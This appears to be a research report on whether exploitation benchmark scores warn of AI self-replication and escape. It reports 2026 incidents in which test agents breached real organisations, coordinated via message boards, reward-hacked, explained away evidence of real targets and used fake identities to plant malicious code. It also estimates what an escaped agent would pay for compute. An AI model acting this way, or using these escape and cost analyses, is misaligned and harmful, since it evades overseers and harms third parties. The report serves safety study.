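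With only five trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect copies to spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but to be hard to stop.

Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Agents that share what they learn could therefore get better at replicating as they spread, although the copies in Air and colleagues' work got worse. A test of a single replication would not detect either effect.

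The experiments drew strong criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the controlling model ran elsewhere and conclude that the experiments do not show self-replication.

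Kurtzer is right that this does not demonstrate an AI system breaking into people's televisions. But Zhou and Freeman describe their tests as simplified, and telling a model to spread is normal in a test of ability. If the controlling model did run elsewhere, the trials resemble Air and colleagues' tests of Claude and GPT, in which one model installed another, which is weaker than self-replication but still relevant to it. The lack of logins matters most for forecasting. Without a break-in, the result shows that a model can find machines and set up copies on them, but it gives forecasters no evidence about the value of exploitation scores.

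Researchers cannot answer such objections by releasing a worm onto real household devices. Uuk and colleagues warn that, for the most dangerous abilities, responsible research may never produce evidence that closely matches real conditions. But experiments can still improve a lot without such a release. Researchers could build an isolated network of devices with ordinary passwords and update schedules, where only some of the devices have a weakness. They could then run many models on it with the same harness, once with copying tools and once without, and measure how much of the difference in replication the models' exploitation scores explain.

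## Break-ins to real systems during AI tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). These accounts describe in detail a few attacks outside any network that researchers had prepared, but they don't show how often such attacks happen.

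It helps to compare the cases by how much exploitation skill the agent needed, what opportunity it had, why it acted, whether it left its confinement and whether it copied itself. If exploitation skill were a good warning sign for escape, models with low exploitation scores should rarely appear among such cases.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for several days. Most of the agents that later caused trouble used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full ability.

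On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for installing software. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the same service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them joined the message board.

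The attack took a lot of skill. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. An agent had also found 14 working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, which helped the attack.

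Exploitation benchmarks usually test one agent at a time, so they miss what a group can do by sharing discoveries. Suppose each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Once one agent in a group finds a working attack, the others only need to copy it. Agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same places, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their failures were independent. But Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running single agent could not have. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on AISI's Zero Energy range, ran code on one of Hugging Face's workers by reproducing an attack that another agent had already worked out. Its own exploitation scores would have been a poor guide to what it could do with that help.

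The agents acted largely because many of them had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this 22%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but either way the agents had run out of legitimate options.

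OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who read many of the agents' records, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored them, so that they could find a way to cheat that worked for everyone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and took part because they expected it to help the group. Testing one agent in isolation for its tendency to break rules would miss this kind of recruitment.

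The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. This doesn't show that it was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that some faulty training tasks had rewarded models for getting around the set-up, and that unauthorised probing of infrastructure had become more common during one of the research model's training runs.

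The tendency also depends heavily on the set-up. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate in the plainer research set-up. These results are preliminary, but a hundredfold difference between set-ups is far larger than most differences between models.

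OpenAI had several chances to reduce its agents' opportunity to attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious network activity that staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The agents then found other flaws. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion.

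The agents escaped, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe them copying a model. The programs they left on Hugging Face's machines carried out instructions, while the models kept running at OpenAI. This made the attack much easier to end, because independent copies on other machines would have carried on. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them.

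On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. A group of agents can thus persist to some extent without replicating. The agents' tasks gave them no reason to copy themselves, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have succeeded if they had tried.

Wijk and colleagues' counts are approximate. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long records to review, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the reading. They caught several mistakes in its analysis and warn that it may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably. OpenAI could also redact their report, but they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

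### Anthropic's models on an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six of those runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The post originally misnamed the test in OpenAI's incident, which OpenAI and METR's investigators both identify as ExploitGym, and Anthropic corrected the name on 3 August.

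All seven runs used capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. According to the instructions, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

The incidents happened as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target and came across a real company with almost the same name. In four separate runs, it attacked that company. In one of them, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
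- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It searched for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped when it recognised the company as real.
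- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. After that it got into an outside organisation's machine and took control using a password it found there.

These attacks required much less skill than the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic says that the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, rather than complex vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had each solved less than 2% of ExploitGym's tasks. Those low scores were not a reason for reassurance, because the targets were easy to break into and the models did not have to break out of the test environment first.

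These agents escaped in the sense used in this report, but they did not have to break through any barrier. Anthropic says that in the first three incidents the models did not deliberately try to escape and did not copy themselves out.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the faulty set-up. It said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real target.

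By September, Anthropic no longer thought this was enough. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

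Throughout its run, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers later showed the replies it had received from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't do so during the task.

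The researchers then edited the record of the incident, adding signs that the internet was real shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, and let the model continue from there. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before. If a false belief had been driving its behaviour, the stronger evidence should have changed what it did.

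When the researchers added a line saying unmistakably that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of the task's limits worked 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model's most recent actions apparently had a strong influence on what it did next.

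Opus 4.7 responded more to being denied permission than to evidence that the company was real. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to be attacked. It continued to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of reruns, and in 67% when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and most of those reruns involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

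The reruns also weakened the encouraging conclusion about the research model. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had originally stopped its attack, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have had about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued for much longer.

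When Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command it used didn't work. Unlike a better exploitation test, a working way to stop would probably have prevented at least one of the four incidents.

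These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns start from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. In September it announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to the records and staff.

### AISI's test with internet access allowed

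AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in which the agents already had internet access, so they did not need to break out of the test environment. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs in total, and had deliberately given the agents access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that this access was intentional and dates AISI's disclosure to 4 August.

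In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade one of its maintainers to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but says that several attempts failed only because people were careful.

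Unlike the other incidents, this one allows a comparison of several models in the same test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not just chance, but the counts are weaker evidence of a real difference than they appear, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions behind, and later agents found and used them.

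The most serious attempt relied on deceiving a person, which exploitation benchmarks don't test. An agent with modest technical skill might be good at deception, and a high exploitation score is a poor guide to whether an agent would try it. Difficulty was again part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

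No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so an escape test would have found no problem, even though these runs included some of the year's most worrying behaviour.

### Similar skill, different behaviour

A few incidents can't show how strongly models differ in their inclinations, so Anthropic built simulated versions and ran eight of its production models through them. The first scenario was a capture-the-flag task that the agent could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic counted runs with a severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. The second consisted of ordinary software and data work that the agent could not finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic made its exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill.

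| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

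Mythos 5.1 is the most capable of these models, according to Anthropic, but it acted harmfully far less often than Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. For this pair, predicting more harmful behaviour from the more skilled model would have been wrong.

Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored (reward hacking). This variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. The two models have the same origin and the exploits were easy, so the difference is very unlikely to come from hacking ability. This result is probably the clearest evidence in these cases that a model's propensity to attack can change while its ability to do so stays about the same.

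Training may also explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its successors. Anthropic had trained two versions of it, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. It released the version without them, partly because staff found it more usable, and now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

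A single test of propensity probably can't fill the gap that exploitation scores leave. Across the eight models in the table, the rank correlation between harmful actions in the hacking task and attempted sandbox escapes is zero. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than any other model but was among the less harmful in the hacking task. The correlation is a rough estimate because it covers only eight models, but it fits the earlier replication studies, in which a model's restraint depended heavily on the situation.

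The large differences between the percentages are more reliable than the percentages themselves. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. Anthropic's assessment favours training. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the newer models could behave worse in real use than in these scenarios. However, in Anthropic's hacking scenario, the models that took a setting for a simulation behaved worse, which complicates the awareness explanation.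 A model might still consider a simulated target acceptable to attack but behave more carefully when it suspects that someone is judging its conduct.

### What these cases can't show

All of these incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI came from hacking tests in which evaluators had switched off the usual safeguards. The agents had instructions to attack something, and many ran for longer than an ordinary user would allow. Anthropic's seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would break into another company.

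This selection also distorts the relationship between skill and incidents. The expected number of incidents is roughly:

runs × chance of an opening × chance of trying × chance of succeeding

Exploitation skill raises an agent's chance of succeeding and, where the agent has to create its own opening, its chance of having one. But evaluators have the most reason to run long, difficult hacking tests on their strongest models, so those models would appear in more incidents even if their skill made no difference. A lower chance of trying can also offset greater skill. In the simulated hacking task, that chance fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1, which would cancel out a two-and-a-half-fold rise in the chance of succeeding.

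The number of runs also matters when comparing organisations. Anthropic's first search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found them in 10 of 122. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in what the agents could reach, so it does not show that agents behaved worse at AISI.

The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Other companies may have similar cases in records they haven't searched.

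Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. This is reassuring about customers' use of those models, but less so about agents that developers run internally, often with fewer safeguards.

Agents have also tried to get past their restrictions outside hacking tests. In May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files it could not reach. The agent tried to break through the internal software service to get them. It failed, but by the end of the month other agents had reached the internet through the same service. In Anthropic's simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, though nobody had asked it to hack anything. Whether an agent makes such an attempt may depend more on having an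 impossible task and a possible way around it than on whether the task is about hacking.

The following table compares the incidents.

| Incident | Exploitation skill needed | Opportunity | Why the agent acted | Left its confinement | Copied itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | High, including previously unknown flaws | Shared internal service, exposed credentials, very large budgets | Impossible tasks and requests from other agents | Yes, by breaking out | None reported |
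| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, four runs | Low | Internet left open by mistake | Took a real company for part of the exercise and assumed permission | Yes, through an open connection | No |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Low, but very persistent | Internet left open by mistake | Kept pursuing the flag and explained away evidence that the targets were real | Yes, through an open connection | No |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Low | Internet left open by mistake | Lost its target and looked for another | Yes, through an open connection | No |
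| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Low | Internet left open by mistake, and no working way to stop | Could not abandon an impossible task | Yes, through an open connection | None reported |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Low in the most serious case, which relied on deception | Internet access allowed on purpose | Pursued a hard and sometimes misconfigured task | No | None reported |

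## What AI penetration testing costs and how it does on real networks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. An agent outside human control would have to obtain its own computing power, which would limit how often it could attack. Cost also limits human attackers, since few people would pay thousands of dollars to break into a small company. Exploitation scores don't reflect these limits, because an agent gets the same credit for a flag whether it spent $5 or $5,000.

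### Cost per success

If an agent can keep trying, and its attempts are independent and cost about the same, then:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An agent that spends $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, so each success costs $50.

The median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its cost per success is also about $168. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, the bottom of the approximate 95% interval, which would raise the cost per success to $222. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes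 All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure raises the model's cost per success from $429 to $468.

The formula strictly requires the mean cost, which a few very long runs could raise well above the median. GPT-5.6 Sol has no estimate because it failed every time.

Cost per success also depends on the spending limit for each attempt. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern on two cyber ranges, with no plateau. The invented figures below assume a gain of five percentage points per doubling.

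| Spending per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | $500 |
| $20 | 7% | $286 |
| $40 | 12% | $333 |
| $80 | 17% | $471 |

A budget of $80 per attempt gives the highest score, but $20 per attempt gives the most break-ins for the money. A success rate published for a large budget can therefore make exploitation look more expensive than it needs to be. But on a defended network, every failed attempt might set off an alarm, so an attacker might prefer to spend more on each attempt and make fewer of them.

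Agents also waste money on attempts that were never going to work. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs by five systems and attributed 58% of the failures to poor planning, such as committing too early to one line of attack. They think the root cause is that agents can't judge how difficult a task is while they are working on it. If failures and successes cost different amounts, the formula becomes:

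expected cost per success = cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − success rate) ÷ success rate

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails four times for every success, on average. If every attempt costs $10, the total cost per success is $50. If successes still cost $10 but the agent gives up on failures after spending $2 on each, the total is only $18.

Deng and colleagues built an agent that estimates difficulty as it goes. It took over four of the five machines in a simulated company network, while earlier systems managed at most two. They doubted that better models alone would fix the planning problems, and thought inventive exploitation was beyond the models of the time. The Zero Energy runs suggest that models have since improved at both. Deng and colleagues also warned that a real system may have no exploitable weakness, unlike a benchmark challenge, which is designed to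 have a solution. That warning still applies, and attackers have to pay for attempts on those systems too.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorised test on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses, and gave the same job to six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, a harness they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor sends out several agents in parallel and a separate component checks their findings. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

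Each finding earned points for its seriousness and for the skill needed to find and exploit it.

| Tester | Place among 15 | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
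| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early on.

Second place out of 15 is impressive for models from 2025, although the ranking depends somewhat on the scoring. By number of valid findings alone, the better version of ARTEMIS would have come third. It also reported two weaknesses that weren't real, and the GPT-5 version reported five, while eight of the ten professionals reported none. Once, ARTEMIS mistook a failed login for a successful one. Four out of five professionals found a serious flaw that required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both versions got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers couldn't load it.

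The study also shows that a benchmark can miss differences in how agents perform on a real network. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the real network, GPT-5 beat half of the professionals with ARTEMIS but came last with CyAgent. Much of the difference seems to come from how long the agents kept working. CyAgent reported that it was finished in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going.

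The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 an hour the researchers estimate for a professional, based on average US pay of about $125,000 a year. The researchers' cost comparison uses the $18-an-hour version, which came seventh.

Cost per valid finding is a better comparison. The table below assumes that ARTEMIS's costs built up at a steady rate, and it counts only the ten scored hours. Someone has to check every finding submitted, so the last column adds $60 for each one, assuming a check takes an hour.

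| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | $590 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
| Ten professionals at $60 an hour | $6,000 | 69 | $87 | $149 |
| Ten professionals at the $2,000 fee | $20,000 | 69 | $290 | $352 |

Once the cost of checking its findings is included, ARTEMIS costs about as much as salaried professionals, though still much less than the fee the researchers paid. An agent acting on its own wouldn't pay anyone to check its findings, but it would waste effort on the false ones. The professionals' 69 findings covered only 49 distinct weaknesses.

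AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its range The Last Ones, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the range in 30% of attempts, so it would cost less per completion than the expert if each attempt cost less than $360. A run of the same length with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

These comparisons don't account for the effects of being detected. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that their defences would normally have blocked. The sample was also too small for statistical tests, and OpenAI helped fund the study. The models used in the study are now well over a year old, so current agents would probably find more vulnerabilities.

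### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on the institute's research platform, which people use for real work. One model found a five-step exploit chain for under £150 in tokens. The chain let an ordinary user access other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens.

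The model started with a researcher's command-line access to a developer's virtual machine, on a staging copy of the platform that held no real data. The £150 therefore covers only the move from ordinary to unauthorised access, and an outsider would have to get in first.

An agent doing research inside an AI company may start with similar access. People directed parts of the exercise, but AISI says an autonomous agent also found the misconfiguration behind the chain. A developer that already spends heavily on running its agents would hardly notice another £150, so cost is unlikely to prevent this kind of attack.

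Tokens are a small part of the total cost, most of which is staff time. One person working two 40-hour weeks at $60 an hour would cost $4,800, several times what the project spent on tokens, and AISI used staff from three teams. AISI found that having a model review the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the exaggerated ones.

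On the platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as unusual. The cost of an undetected attack therefore depends partly on which system the defender has bought.

Other parts of the British government use models this way. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said they were finding weaknesses that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to uncover. That suggests models save a lot of labour, but it is an official's impression rather than a measurement.

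### What criminals are doing with cheap agents

In November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined agent software designed for authorised testing with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Criminals may therefore pay less than official prices.

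Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks was new, and that the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no abilities they would normally lack. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and were cheap to run at scale. This suggests that falling costs can make attacks more common even if the best agents' exploitation scores do not rise.

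People were running these agents and choosing what to attack, so this is not evidence of autonomy. CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In its example, an agent took 90 minutes to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, but a person had chosen the target and told the agent to find a way in. CrowdStrike also sells security services, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise striking cases.

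Field reports are also slow and incomplete. On 3 November, British officials said that vendors were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported an increase that had begun in September. Victims may have taken a while to notice and report the attacks. The agents in these attacks are noisy and easy to detect, so the reports probably undercount attacks by quieter agents.

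### What an independent agent would have to pay for

For an agent that runs on machines it has broken into, the cost of computing power is roughly:

cost per hour = cost per break-in ÷ (share of break-ins that yield a suitable machine × hours until the owner removes the agent)

Suppose a break-in costs $168, as on Zero Energy, and the owner removes the agent after ten days, the median time to detect an intrusion that Air and colleagues cite. If every break-in yielded a suitable machine, the computing power would cost $0.70 an hour. If only one in a hundred did, it would cost $70. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented to illustrate how much the cost depends on the supply of suitable machines. Detection time matters just as much, since the hourly cost would stay the same if break-ins became ten times cheaper but owners found intruders in one day instead of ten.

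The agent would also need computing power before its first attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second, according to Zorz. A copy limited to 100 tokens a second would need more than eight days to process the same number.

A model that breaks into machines more often does not necessarily use less computing power to copy itself. If every attempt in Air and colleagues' experiment took an hour, Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on one processor and copied itself in 33% of attempts, used about 3 processor-hours per working copy. Qwen3.5-122B, which ran on two processors and copied itself in 19% of attempts, used about 10.5, even though it broke in slightly more often. These figures exclude the processors on the target machine, which the copy needs in order to run.

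Hardware may become a smaller obstacle, since Zhou and Freeman ran a model on 15 television boxes that cost about $825 in total. An agent would still need to buy or take over such devices and keep them connected.

An agent with money could rent machines instead of breaking into them, if it could pass the identity checks that models had trouble with in AISI's tests, but it would have to keep paying. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour on Zero Energy, so running it continuously for 30 days would cost almost $8,000, or 47 times as much as one successful attack. This is only a rough guide, because an agent running its own weights would pay for processors instead of paying OpenAI's prices. But if its running costs are anywhere near that high, cheaper break-ins would do little to reduce its total costs.

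### Falling cost as a warning sign

Cost is still informative after a test has saturated. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same score on Zero Energy, but the median cost fell by 61% from the first to the second. An evaluator who tracked only the score would miss this progress.

However, forecasters can't use cost per success to predict a first success, because it can't be calculated until a model succeeds. On Zero Energy, they had no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, then $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra. Before a first success, scores for partial progress are more useful.

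The cost of an attack can fall because the model needs fewer tokens, because someone built a better harness, or because the company cut its prices. A price cut makes attacks cheaper, but it doesn't make a model better at installing a copy of itself or getting out of a sandbox. Evaluators should publish token counts along with costs, as AISI did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Falling exploitation costs look like a better warning of human misuse than rising scores, since criminals care about price and can already buy what they need. They are a much weaker warning of autonomy, because an agent inside an AI company can already afford an attack like the one on AISI's platform, and one outside would probably spend far more on staying in operation than on breaking in. The cost of a copy of an agent that is still running a month later would be a more useful figure for autonomy risk. Researchers who run replication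 experiments could start by recording the tokens and processor time used for each working copy, including failed attempts.

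## Whether exploitation scores rise ahead of other measures of autonomy

An exploitation score is a useful warning of replication only if it rises before the ability to replicate does, and early enough for people to act. Checking this requires measurements that stay comparable over several generations of models. Most benchmarks saturate too soon, so the most useful records are of time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

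### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures a cyber time horizon with a suite of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. The length of each exercise is the time a human expert would need. The institute timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then looks at how a model's success rate falls as the exercises get longer. The usual curve for this is:

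chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. AISI now focuses on the 80% horizon. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If *b* is the same for every model, both horizons double at the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

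In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single result. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

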